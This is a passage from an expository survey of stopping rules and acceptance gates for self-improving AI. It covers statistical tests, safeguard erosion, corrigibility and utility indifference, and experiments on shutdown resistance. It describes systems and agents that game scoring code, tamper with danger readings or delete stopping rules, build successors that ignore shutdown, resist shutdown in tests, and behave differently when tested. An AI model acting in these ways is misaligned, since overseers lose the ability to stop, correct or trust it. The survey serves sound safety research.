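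The budget accounts for many rounds, but not for repeated looks at the results within a round. Statisticians handle these with e-values, measures of evidence that remain valid whenever one stops. An e-value is the wealth of an imaginary gambler who bets that a change is an improvement. In ZayxShawn's method, the gambler starts with 1 unit, and the old and new versions of the system attempt the same problems. The gambler bets only on problems that exactly one version solves, each time staking half of the current wealth on the new version, so a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss halves it.

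If the change is useless, the bets are at best fair and the expected wealth never exceeds 1. The chance of ever reaching 20 units is therefore at most 1 in 20, since a higher chance would push the expected wealth above 1. People can check the wealth after every problem and accept the change as soon as it reaches 20, and the chance of accepting a useless change stays within 5%. Eight wins in a row are enough, because $1.5^8 \approx 25.6$. With one loss, it takes ten wins.

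We can combine the two ideas by requiring a wealth of $1/\alpha_k$ in round $k$:

| Round | Share of the budget | Wealth required | Wins in a row required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 40 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.83% | 120 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 2,200 | 19 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 202,000 | 31 |

The required winning streak grows slowly, but few real improvements win every time. A gambler who bets half the money each time tends to lose money unless the new version wins more than about 63% of the problems that count, so small improvements usually fail the test. Smaller bets can detect small improvements but need more data.

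ZayxShawn uses the same threshold of 20 in every round, without a shrinking budget. In tests with one large improvement hidden among doubtful edits, his gate accepted only the improvement. For the largest model, the average gain was 74 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 4 over five runs. The usual rule averaged a gain of 54 points, with a standard deviation of 30, because harmful edits ruined some runs. His guarantee covers each candidate separately, so it does not prevent errors from accumulating over a long run.

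### Statistical Gödel Machines

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, extend the guarantee to the whole run. They replace the proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needs for each rewrite with a statistical test:

1. The system proposes changes and may try them out on development data.
2. The surrounding software freezes the chosen candidate, the current version, the score and the method of drawing test cases.
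3. It records the round's share of the error budget as spent before it reveals any results. A failed or interrupted test gets no refund.
4. It compares the two versions on newly drawn cases and installs the candidate only if the evidence is strong enough for that share.
5. The next proposal starts from whichever version is now in place.

The chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement is at most 5% if each test is valid given everything that happened before it and the system cannot alter the evaluator, the test data or the budget records. If the score also keeps the same meaning and only accepted changes alter the system, there is at least a 95% chance that the system's true score never falls. A procedure that rejects every change would also meet this guarantee, so experiments are needed to check whether useful changes are accepted.

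In one experiment, a system adjusted a method of numerical integration and was scored on the share of 36 functions it integrated accurately enough. A simple rule that accepted any change that looked better in eight quick comparisons made at least one error in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. The Statistical Gödel Machine made no errors and raised the final score from 75.8% to 77.7%, but used about nine times as many comparisons. A separate test at the 5% level in each round also made no errors, used fewer comparisons than the Statistical Gödel Machine and scored very slightly higher. With a stricter definition of accuracy, even the simple rule made no errors, so the extra testing had no benefit.

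In four sets of simulated runs, the shared budget reduced the share of runs with any error from 3.35–3.95% to 0.15–0.20%. Nearly all the errors it prevented were changes with no effect, and the system improved less in every set. A change with a modest real benefit had a 28.7% chance of passing at the 5% level, but only a 4.6% chance at the stricter level for round 10.

Wu and colleagues also tried the procedure on an image classifier. The first candidate was right on 3,941 test draws where the old version was wrong, and wrong on 954 where the old version was right, so the software installed it. The second had scored 0.43 points higher in development, but the corresponding counts were 401 and 405, so the software rejected it. On separate images, the first change raised accuracy from 65.4% to 77.4%, and the second would have added only 0.04 points. The trial shows that the procedure works in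 practice, but two decisions are too few to show how often it errs over a long run.

The shrinking budget can also end self-improvement. Wu and colleagues prove that if the evidence from each test has a fixed maximum strength, the system will accept only finitely many changes. The gate then acts as a stopping rule for the whole process, even if useful improvements remain. Tests that grow over time can avoid this.

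### Allowing a share of errors

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) allows some errors in exchange for more progress. Its method, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted changes that lower the true score by at least a chosen tolerance. In the main experiments, the limit is 30% and the tolerance is 10 percentage points.

TRUST also uses betting and a budget, but a test at level $\alpha_t$ takes only $\alpha_t/(R+1)$ from the budget, where $R$ is the number of changes accepted so far. One more error matters less when it is one of many accepted changes. By default, a 30-round run uses 1 percentage point of its 30% budget per round. The first candidate is therefore tested at the 1% level and needs a wealth of 100. After two acceptances, the level rises to 3% and the required wealth falls to 33. A language model can assign more of the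 budget to promising candidates. The limit on errors holds even if the model judges badly, because the model sets each level before the test begins.

Gao and colleagues compared five gates on two language models and three benchmarks, with five runs of each combination. These are the averages:

| Gate | Accepted changes that were not improvements | Final gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Any higher score | 45.6% | 23.6 |
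| Betting test for each candidate | 1.1% | 22.4 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Bernstein bound | 0% | 0.0 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding bound | 0% | 2.8 |
| TRUST | 2.8% | 24.8 |

The two Statistical Gödel Machines accepted only three changes combined across all runs. They used older statistical bounds instead of betting, so a betting version might have accepted more. The simplest gate finished with nearly as much gain as TRUST but accepted many bad changes. Its largest fall from an earlier peak averaged 5.0 points, compared with 0.05 for TRUST.

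The experiments went much better than the guarantee requires. Under the guarantee, three in ten accepted changes could each lose 10 points or more, and any number could lose 9, because losses below the tolerance don't count toward the limit. The guarantee also assumes that reusing test problems inflates a bad candidate's score by no more than a preset amount, which was 2 points in the main experiments. Gao and colleagues have no way to determine that amount from data.

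Both guarantees apply only to the chosen score on the chosen kind of task. Wu and colleagues state that no budget can repair a badly specified objective, contaminated test data or a changed evaluator. Even an error-free test would accept the harmful updates in Moser and colleagues' six-task example, because each update raises the time-limited score.

Which error the test limits also matters. The gates above install a change only when there is strong evidence for it, so the system stays as it was when the evidence is unclear. A stopping rule that fires only on strong evidence of danger would let the process continue in that case. Its 5% error limit would apply to needless stops, not to how often it misses a real danger. To limit those misses, people would have to require evidence of safety before each further step.

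### How a test wears out

Each test result reveals something about the test. Suppose an exam has 100 yes-or-no questions and returns only a total score. Someone who knows nothing about the subject hands in 100 random answer sheets, then reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below half. They make a final sheet by choosing the most common answer to each question across the 100 sheets. This sheet scores about 79% on the same exam, but only about 50% on a new one. A self-modifying system that keeps any change that raises its score can unintentionally extract information about the test in a similar way.

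ZayxShawn observes that a larger test only postpones the problem, and that fresh questions for every round are rarely available. A gate that returns only "accept" or "refuse", like the hidden audit in the Atari experiments, reveals less about the test than one that reports scores. But after 20 such results, a system may have followed any of about a million paths. With 1,000 test items, Hoeffding's bound limits the overestimate for a single program chosen in advance to 3.9 points, with 95% confidence. Covering every program on those million paths raises that limit to 9.2 points.

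Drawing items at random from a large fixed pool helps up to a point. Wu and colleagues did this with about 50,000 images, some of which appeared in both tests. Each new draw gives a fair estimate of accuracy on the pool, but the pool may become less representative of other images once the system has adapted to it. TRUST instead requires more evidence when it is likely to reuse a problem. Without this correction, 23% of the accepted changes in one setting were not improvements, and a strong version of the correction reduced that share to zero.

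### Capping what the system can become

Another approach is to limit which programs the system can ever reach. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, propose two gates for each new version. Its error on held-out data must fall by a margin, and it must belong to a family of limited capacity that people fixed before they saw the data.

Capacity here means the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of yes-or-no predictors can label in every possible way. A polynomial of degree 3 can separate any four points on a line into any two groups. A polynomial of degree 49 can do the same for 50 points, so it could match every answer in a 50-item test even if the answers were random. A system that can keep raising the degree will eventually pass any such test, and its score will then be no evidence of how well it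 handles new data.

Let $K$ be the cap on capacity, $n$ the number of held-out examples and $\delta$ the accepted chance of failure. With high probability, the measured error of every predictor in the family is then within about

$$\varepsilon \approx \sqrt{\frac{K + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

of its true error. The first gate accepts a change only if the measured error falls by at least $2\varepsilon + \tau$. Each version's measurement may be off by $\varepsilon$, so the true error falls by at least $\tau$. Because the bound covers the whole family at once, the system can reuse the same data any number of times. The rule also limits how long improvement can last. If the error starts at 30%, the best predictor in the family has an error of 10%, and $\tau$ is 2 points, the gate can accept at most ten changes.

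The cap has to apply to the combined capacity of all the predictors the system can reach. A version that contains a single fixed predictor has a capacity of zero, but a system that can switch to any such version can reach every possible predictor, and their combined capacity is unlimited. Wang and colleagues prove that a general guarantee of learning from finite data still holds under self-modification if and only if this combined capacity is bounded.

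The rule is hard to use on large systems. If we set the unstated constant in the formula to 1, then with 10,000 examples and a capacity of 100, $\varepsilon$ is about 10 points, so a change would have to improve the score by more than 20. Neural networks with billions of parameters have far greater capacity, yet they often do well on new data for reasons the theory does not explain. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that nobody yet has a practical estimate of capacity that stays valid when a system changes several parts at once. The gate must also stay fixed, or be replaced only by one that enforces the same cap, because otherwise the system could gain by loosening it.

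### Losing safeguards one at a time

A series of changes can weaken a system even if no single change causes visible harm. In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) studied an agent whose notes contained login details, some of which belonged to other people. Four written safeguards protected those accounts. The first labelled each note with its owner. The others told the agent to use a login only if it matched the requester's own, to check the account after logging in, and never to act for anyone else.

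With the main language model, either of the first two safeguards was enough alone. Deleting one while another still worked caused new harm in only 1.6% of risky tasks, compared with 42.2% for deletions that left the agent unprotected. Liu and Long call a deletion masked if another safeguard still works. They define the margin as the number of further deletions needed to leave the agent unprotected, meaning that it causes harm in more than 5% of risky tasks. The margin was 2 at the start.

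They ran 411 improvement loops under ten gate rules. In most loops, each of eight rounds proposed deleting one safeguard, and the gate usually compared the versions on 40 tasks, of which about four were risky. The table gives the results of six loops per rule, with the final instructions also tried on a weaker model:

| The gate accepts a deletion if | Loops that ended unprotected | Average final margin | Misuse with a weaker model |
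|---|---|---|---|
| The agent solves more tasks | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% |
| It also causes no new harm on those tasks | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% |
| It also passes a harm audit of 120 runs | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% |
| It solves more tasks and stays protected if any one remaining safeguard fails | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% |
| The gain in solved tasks is statistically significant | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

Another rule split the tasks in half and required a gain on one half and no loss on the other. Two of six loops still ended unprotected. With the harm audit, no loop ended unprotected, but spare safeguards were still lost. Losing them caused harm when a weaker model, which relied mainly on the ownership labels, used the same instructions. It made little difference with two stronger models.

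The significance test did well here because deleting the safeguards brought almost no real gain in score. In a second environment, an agent deleted old server entries under a tight limit on steps. It solved 30% of ordinary tasks with all four safeguards and 100% with none. Deleting a safeguard there did improve the score, and the significance test let 13 of 18 loops across three models lose protection.

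More data made this worse. When one safeguard lowered the success rate by 15 percentage points, all six loops kept it with gates that used 20 tasks, but all six deleted it with gates that used 40. The larger test more reliably detected the gain from deleting the safeguard, so the gates approved the deletion. This is Goodhart's law without any statistical error, because the score omitted the safeguard's value.

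Two remedies worked better. Software can restore the safety text after every edit, but people must know which text matters for safety. The gate can also test each version with one safeguard removed at a time. In the server environment, this testing kept every loop protected but lowered success by 35 points. Because So and colleagues planted most of the deletions themselves, their results show how gates respond to proposed deletions but not how often real systems propose them.

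### Stopping on a measure of drift

Instead of judging each edit separately, people can track how far a system has moved from where it began. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, had a language model with 8 billion parameters repeatedly revise its answers to 189 tasks in coding, mathematics and truthfulness. They combined four differences between the current and original responses into a Goal Drift Index:

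$$\text{GDI} = 0.38\,\Delta_{\text{meaning}} + 0.29\,\Delta_{\text{distribution}} + 0.21\,\Delta_{\text{structure}} + 0.12\,\Delta_{\text{vocabulary}} .$$

The distribution term compares sets of recent responses instead of single ones. The index always compares the system with its starting point, so a long series of changes cannot go unnoticed just because each one is small.

Sahoo and colleagues chose the weights and the threshold of 0.44 to best match people's labels of whether a few responses had drifted. They report six tasks in this calibration set in one place and 18 in another, with three rounds of revision per task. The main runs lasted up to 20 rounds, so the threshold was used far beyond the three rounds that people had checked.

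The process stops if the index passes the threshold, if quality changes by less than 0.01 for three rounds, or if the estimated risk of losing earlier gains is too high. It also stops after a maximum number of rounds, or when the share of explicit constraints satisfied falls to zero, which happens only when every constraint, such as a ban on invented facts, fails.

Quality rose by 18.3% in coding, 16.8% in mathematics and 3.8% in truthfulness, and the average index in each area was between 0.32 and 0.35. The truthfulness tasks produced 170 constraint violations, more than half of them fabrications. Sahoo and colleagues expect that an unmonitored system would have drifted more, but they didn't test one, so we can't tell whether the stopping rules prevented any harm. They also give two different figures for the share of tasks that converged, 27.5% and 91.5%, so it is unclear how most runs ended.

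The index measures difference, whether good or bad. Correcting a wrong answer raises it, but inserting "not" into a safety instruction may barely change it. If each of the four parts lies between 0 and 1, as Sahoo and colleagues intend, no single part can trigger a stop, because the largest weight is 0.38 and the threshold is 0.44. A response on an unrelated subject would score only about 0.5 for meaning, which adds 0.19 to the index.

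The starting responses stay fixed, but other parts of the measure can change. Sahoo and colleagues say that new kinds of tasks or models require fresh calibration, that human evaluators may change their standards, and that a system designed to evade the index might succeed. The meaning term also depends on a neural network's internal representation of the text. If that network is the one being modified, the modifications also alter the measure of drift, so people would need to keep a frozen copy of the network for the comparison.

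## When selection or the system's own goals favour a rule that stays silent

People who use a metric to discard harmful changes keep the harmful changes that the metric misses. Over many rounds, the metric can stop detecting anything, even if nothing in the system aims at that result. A system with its own goals may add to the problem, because being stopped usually interferes with those goals.

### Selection without intention

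Suppose a process produces 1,000 candidate changes, of which 100 are harmful. Five of the harmful ones also blind the metric, perhaps by breaking the code that would have detected the harm. A gate that discards every change with visible harm removes 95 and keeps 905, including the five that blind the metric. Those five made up 5% of the harmful changes before selection and make up 100% of the harmful changes that remain.

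The gate still cuts the share of harmful changes from 10% to about 0.6%, but the risk accumulates when changes build on one another. If the system installs one survivor per round, each from a fresh batch with the same mix, the chance that it has installed a blinding change is about 5% after ten rounds and 43% after a hundred. Once it has installed one, harmful changes get through at the original rate of 10%, and a stopping rule that relies on the same metric doesn't fire. The example also assumes that harmless changes never blind the metric. If 5% of them do, the system has probably installed a blinding change after 13 rounds.

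Programs far too simple to have intentions have done something similar. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs, includes an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria. His "organisms" were small programs that copied themselves with mutations. Those that performed certain tasks ran faster and so replicated faster. Ofria wanted to study how organisms become robust to harmful mutations, so he tried to stop replication rates from improving. After every mutation, the software paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

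Replication rates stayed constant at first, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. He then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as in the normal environment. This helped, but the organisms evolved to perform the accelerating tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could replicate faster afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and deleting, in real time, any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

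The same collection describes GenProg, which repairs faulty programs by evolving them. One evolved program deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the scoring code then gave every program a perfect score. In another project, the score limited processor time to prevent runaway computation. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because sleeping uses no processor time. A limit on elapsed time would have stopped them.

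The argument from selection fails if blinding changes are rare enough. With five in a million candidates instead of five in a thousand, a hundred rounds carry a risk of only about 0.06%. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, expects such changes to be uncommon. In Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, he argues that a bug has to be very specific to leave a program behaving almost as intended while subtly changing what it optimizes. He also expects fewer rounds than people often assume, because ten improvements of 30% each make a system more than 13 times as efficient. In the example above, ten rounds carry a risk of 5%. But Christiano is discussing engineers' accidental errors. In Ofria's experiment, selection favoured organisms that passed the test without being slow, so they became common.

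An independent second measure also weakens the argument. If it detects 80% of harmful changes, including those that stop the first measure from detecting harm, only one of the five gets through. If it misses the same changes as the first measure, all five do. Christiano thinks it unlikely that one unforeseen situation would cause errors in several different supervisory systems at once, and suggests that earlier versions of a system could watch later ones.

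The damage also builds up only if later versions inherit it. People can restore the scoring code from a clean copy before each round, so that a change to it affects only one round. This would not have helped Ofria, whose test was intact. The organisms carried the behaviour that defeated the test and passed it on to their descendants.

### Reflective stability

Selection depends on which changes happen to arise, but a system that plans could look for a way to avoid being stopped. Whether it would do so depends on its goals, and on whether it would keep those goals if it could rewrite them. The Alignment Forum entry *reflective stability* defines an agent as reflectively stable in some regard if, when it can build a successor or modify its own code, it "will only construct a successor that thinks similarly in that regard". Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* gives the example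 of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people because he knows he would kill after taking it, and he objects to that now.

A property can persist without being reflectively stable. A stopping rule on a chip that nobody can rewrite persists whatever the agent's goals are, but it is reflectively stable only if an agent that could remove it would always choose to keep it. An agent can also lose a stable goal by accident. As *preference stability* points out, a less advanced agent may want to keep its goals but not understand which modifications would preserve them.

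An agent can also lose a property that it would be willing to keep. For example, a satisficer is an agent that accepts any plan whose expected utility meets a threshold, say 10. It would approve of a successor that is also a satisficer, but it would equally approve of one that maximizes utility without limit, provided it expected a utility of at least 10 from the result. It could therefore lose its moderation in a single step.

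### Which agents would keep their goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when an agent that can rewrite itself would leave its utility function alone. At each step, their agent chooses an action in the world and also the utility function it will have at the next step. Its behaviour depends on how it values the future:

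| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects its future choices to follow | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Its current or its future policy (the result is the same) | Replaces its utility function |
| Ignorant | Its current utility function | Its current policy | Is indifferent, and may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its current utility function | The policy it will have after the change | Avoids changes that would make it pursue its current goals less well |

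In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A bug lets it enter a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. If each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, the command guarantees a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10, the most the agent could get. A hedonistic agent enters the command, but a realistic agent doesn't, because it foresees that its future self would no longer try to win at chess.

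Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent makes only harmless modifications. Each new policy does as well as the first, judged by the original utility function, in the situations that actually arise. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains an earlier proof for an agent that modifies itself only if it gains by doing so. The proof by Everitt and colleagues also covers agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options.

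The result assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do. It also covers only the utility function, not the information the agent receives. The realistic chess player would not rewrite its goal, but it might rewrite the chess program to report wins that never happened. These agents are mathematical idealizations, and a trained language model may not match any of them.

### A stop condition with payoffs

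Suppose a realistic agent has a task worth 100 to it if it finishes and 20 if a stopping rule interrupts it. There is a 30% chance that a danger reading will reach the threshold, which makes the rule fire. For an effort that costs 5, the agent can either delete the rule or tamper with the measuring pipeline so that the reading stays low. The table gives the expected value of each option under three versions of the agent's goal:

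| Option | Goal ignores the rule | Running on after a high reading is worth −200 | Running on when actually dangerous is worth −200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everything alone | 76 | 76 | 76 |
| Delete the rule | 95 | 5 | 5 |
| Keep the reading low | 95 | 95 | 5 |

If an agent's goal gives no weight to a stopping rule, the agent gains from deleting the rule. Arbital's *Utility indifference* therefore warns against simply adding a shutdown function to an agent's code. An agent that understands and can edit its code would remove the function because it interferes with the agent's goal.

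The second version makes the rule reflectively stable, meaning the agent would keep it and want its successors to keep it too. But the agent's best option is to tamper with the reading so that the rule never fires. Yudkowsky's improvements counter has the same weakness if the system can alter the count that determines its penalties. The third version removes the incentive to tamper, but only because the agent's goal refers to the danger itself, and people would have to specify that danger correctly.

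The other two kinds of agent would act differently. An ignorant agent would expect to go on obeying the rule even after deleting it, so it would see the deletion as wasted effort. A hedonistic agent would give itself a goal that every outcome satisfies. According to Everitt and colleagues, it might then care only about surviving to enjoy that satisfaction, or it might not mind being shut down.

### The shutdown problem

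The agent in the example has no reason to tamper with anything if being stopped is worth as much to it as carrying on. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, looked for a utility function that achieves this. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when people try to correct it, and they use a shutdown button as their test case. The utility function should:

1. make the agent shut down when someone presses the button;
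2. give it no reason to prevent this;
3. give it no reason to cause this;
4. make it build successors and helpers only if they also obey shutdown commands;
5. otherwise make it pursue its normal goal.

The fourth requirement matters most for self-modification because every change produces a successor. If the current version obeys the rule but doesn't pass it on, the rule protects people only until the next update.

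A fixed reward for shutting down easily violates the second or third requirement. Suppose there is again a 30% chance of a shutdown, and finishing the task is worth 100. With a shutdown reward of 20, the agent would give up as much as 24 to prevent the shutdown. With a reward of 150, it would give up as much as 35 to guarantee the shutdown. Only a reward of exactly 100 removes both incentives, and the required reward changes whenever the agent's prospects change.

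*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes using the high reward. An agent that wants to be shut down would press its own button if it escaped human control, so the desire works as a tripwire for dangerous abilities. But an agent that cannot reach the button may try to manipulate people into pressing it, perhaps by doing harm. Soares and colleagues raised this problem, but the paper treats it as less serious than they do.

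### Why indifference is not enough

Utility indifference, a technique devised by Stuart Armstrong, adjusts the reward for shutdown as the agent's prospects change. Let $U_N$ be the utility function for normal work and $U_S$ the one for shutting down properly. If nobody presses the button, the agent gets $U_N$. If somebody does, it gets $U_S + f(a)$, where $a$ is the action it took beforehand and

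$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}; a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{pressed}; a].$$

The first term makes up for the work the agent can no longer do, and the second cancels the utility it expects from shutting down. Its expected utility is then the same whether or not anyone presses the button, so it has no incentive to make a press more or less likely. After a press, $f(a)$ is fixed, and the agent does best by shutting down properly.

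The technique fails the fourth requirement. Suppose the agent can build a successor that obeys the button, at a small cost, or one that ignores it:

| | Successor obeys | Successor ignores the button |
|---|---|---|
| $U_N$ if nobody presses | 99 | 100 |
| $U_S$ if somebody presses | 50 | −1,000 |
| Compensation $f$ | 49 | 1,100 |
| Total if somebody presses | 99 | 100 |

The agent builds the disobedient successor to gain a single point. If the disaster were ten times worse, the compensation would rise to match it and the agent would make the same choice. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent would not give up even the smallest amount of performance in its normal work to preserve its shutdown behaviour. This holds even if the agent has no reason to avoid being stopped, because it gains nothing from keeping the button working.

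Indifference also gives the agent an incentive to arrange its own shutdown in all but the best outcomes, which violates the third requirement. Before it knows whether anyone will press the button, the agent acts as if nobody will. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button after tails, it expects 10, because it assumes the button will stay unpressed, which would mean the coin landed heads.

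Soares and colleagues doubt that explicit penalties, such as one for building successors without shutdown buttons, would help, because the agent would still have a reason to look for loopholes. They also warn against telling the agent to preserve the button at all costs, because it might then spend enormous resources checking and rechecking that it could still shut down. They leave the problem open.

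### Later replies

Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, argues that the failure comes partly from the model, which places the agent's reward function outside the world, where nothing can damage it. His model makes the reward function part of the world, so the agent has a reason to protect it. His simulated agent runs a car factory and gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car until people press a button. After that, each petrol car gives a reward of −2, and only electric cars give a positive reward. An uncorrected agent spends resources on lobbying people to delay the press, but an agent with Holtman's version of the compensation does no lobbying.

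The compensation alone does not make the agent protect the equipment it will need after the button is pressed. It refuses to give up one car to save its ability to build electric cars. Holtman therefore adds a large penalty for any situation in which the agent could no longer achieve a minimum level of performance after the press. With this penalty, the agent protects the equipment and chooses a stoppable helper over an unstoppable one that costs the same. Before, it was indifferent between the two helpers.

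Holtman states that the design meets all five requirements, but he partly assumes the fourth. His agent would have no reason to give a stop function to a helper that makes only petrol engines, because the reward function counts finished cars. He expects capable agents to prefer helpers they can redirect, and assumes that this will be enough. His proof also excludes hostile worlds. In one simulation, a visitor offers the agent extra petrol cars if it switches off its own correction, and the agent accepts when offered six. With a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, it requires 5,006 cars, but the penalty also makes it easier to blackmail with threats to change that function.

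One of his practical suggestions is to let the agent keep its normal goal only while an operations centre sends it signed permission messages at regular intervals. If the messages stop, the agent treats the silence as a press of the button, so a broken connection leads to a stop. People must still decide whether to send the next message, so they need a reliable measure of danger.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that, under six assumptions, an agent will reliably prevent a shutdown if it prefers what it expects without one, and reliably cause a shutdown if it prefers what it expects with one (Thorstad, 2026, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*). The assumptions include consistent preferences, planning by working backwards from later choices, and no aversion to tampering with the shutdown button in itself. Thornley's solution is an agent that prefers one outcome to another only if both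 last equally long, so it has no preference between running for a short time and running for a long time. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives the related condition that an agent's preferences about shutdown and its preferences about everything else should not depend on each other.

Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others trained agents of this kind to collect coins in small grid worlds. The agents chose almost evenly between short and long runs and collected nearly as many coins as possible in each. Thorstad objects that choosing this way wastes opportunities. If a short run offers 1 coin and a long one 100, such an agent averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent gets 100. The grid-world agents could not build successors, so the experiments did not test the fourth requirement.

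Thorstad doubts that the shutdown problem is as hard as the theorems suggest. A request to shut down is evidence that people expect harm, so an agent that cares about their wishes may come to prefer stopping. This argument depends on the agent caring about those wishes and believing that people are right to expect harm. It also applies only when someone makes a request, so a stopping rule that stays silent gives the agent no such evidence.

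### Would a system decline to improve itself?

A realistic agent protects its goals, so it might refuse to modify itself even without a stopping rule. The law professor Salib (2024) makes this case in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. Many arguments for AI risk rest on the claims that a capable system can have almost any goal, that most goals give it reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown, and that nobody knows how to reliably give it the right goal. Salib argues that an AI has the same reasons to fear a more capable successor.

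Copying an AI's goal into its successor may not help. If the AI wants to maximize the number of paper clips it makes itself, a successor with the same goal will compete with it for metal. Training the successor on the same reward may not help either, because systems can learn to pursue things that merely accompanied the reward. In an experiment Salib cites, an agent learned to collect keys and open chests in a setting where keys were scarce. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Similarly, an AI rewarded for paper clips might come to value bending metal, while its successor learns to value casting it. The first AI would then regard its successor as a failure, however many paper clips the successor made.

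Salib next argues that an AI would find it easiest to recognize the risk from a successor, harder to improve itself, and hardest to ensure that the successor shared its goals. He expects an AI to acquire these abilities in that order, so it would understand the danger before it could create a successor, and would wait. He predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, at least if the AIs can influence it.

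Salib's first step requires an agent that judges successors by its present goals. A hedonistic agent would not object to new goals, and an ignorant one would overlook their effects. The modification must also put the goals at risk. Retraining may do so, but a faster search tool probably does not, and Salib accepts that better hardware would be a relatively safe improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine made large gains without changing its underlying model.

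Even a realistic agent might take the risk. Suppose it can achieve a value of 10 by itself. A successor would achieve 100 if it shared the agent's goals, but would leave the agent with −50 if it did not. Building the successor is worthwhile if the chance of shared goals is above 40%. Salib's conclusion therefore depends on how likely and how harmful a mismatch is, not just on whether one is possible.

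The evidence for Salib's ordering is also limited. He observes that GPT-4 could explain the risk, but a model that can explain a risk may not act on it. The coding agent in Irregular's experiment retrained its own model although nobody had asked it to. This doesn't refute his argument, because the agent may have had no lasting goals to protect. But if current agents lack such goals, it gives them no reason to stop.

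Finally, Salib argues that AIs could collectively refrain from modifying themselves even under competitive pressure, because there may be few of them and they might be able to read each other's code. But people also modify AI systems. When developers retrain a model, its reluctance matters only if it can resist them, and Salib suggests that AIs might obstruct human research.

This would be a poor substitute for a stopping rule. The system would stop when a change threatened its own goals, whether or not the change was dangerous to people. It would have the same reason to resist a repair as a harmful update. Everitt and colleagues list this as a drawback of realistic agents, which would resist their designers' attempts to correct a badly chosen utility function.

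### What tests show about current models

Experiments can show that a model continued after a signal to stop, but its motive is harder to establish. Thorstad describes a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, they warned each model that its next request for a problem would trigger a shutdown. Three of the models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided the shutdown and continued in 88% to 95% of cases. When they were instructed to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%.

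The models may have been trying to preserve themselves, or they may have seen the shutdown as an obstacle to their assigned task. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found support for the second explanation. Three leading models stopped resisting when the instructions explained how to shut down, or why. Thorstad adds that continuing did no serious harm in these tests, so they are weak evidence of what a model would do when continuing was seriously harmful. Still, a model that misunderstands a stop signal keeps running just like one that resists it. The explanation matters mainly for choosing a remedy, since clearer instructions can fix a misunderstanding.

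OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as Zvi Mowshowitz quoted it in November 2026, reported that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being tested and did better in some tests at evading monitors. These findings about behaviour in tests do not establish that the model wanted to avoid being stopped, or that it behaved well because it recognized a test.

A stopping rule can fail even without such a motive, as Ofria's organisms showed. Failure depends on whether the model behaves differently in tests and in ordinary use. Suppose a rule fires when a model acts dangerously in more than 0.5% of test cases. If the true rate is 1% in both settings, the rule fires even if the model recognizes the tests. If the rate is 1% in ordinary use but only 0.1% in tests, the rule does not fire, and people can discover the problem only by measuring what the model does outside the tests.

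## Whether a system can trust its successors to stop

An agent that is willing to stop and reads its danger measure correctly can still run forever, because each version leaves the stopping to the next. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) found this problem while studying how a program could prove that a rewritten version of itself is safe. MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists an early note on the problem by Yudkowsky, "The Procrastination Paradox".

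### The button that nobody presses

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent whose only goal is that someone presses a certain button. It doesn't matter when. At each step the agent can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, its code stays the same and it faces the same choice at the next step. The agent reasons like this:

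1. Suppose I don't press the button now.
2. At the next step, I will either press it or have found a proof that someone will press it even if I wait again.
3. What I prove is true, so someone will press the button in either case.
4. Therefore I can wait.

The same reasoning works at every step, so the agent never presses the button, although at every step it has "proved" that someone will.

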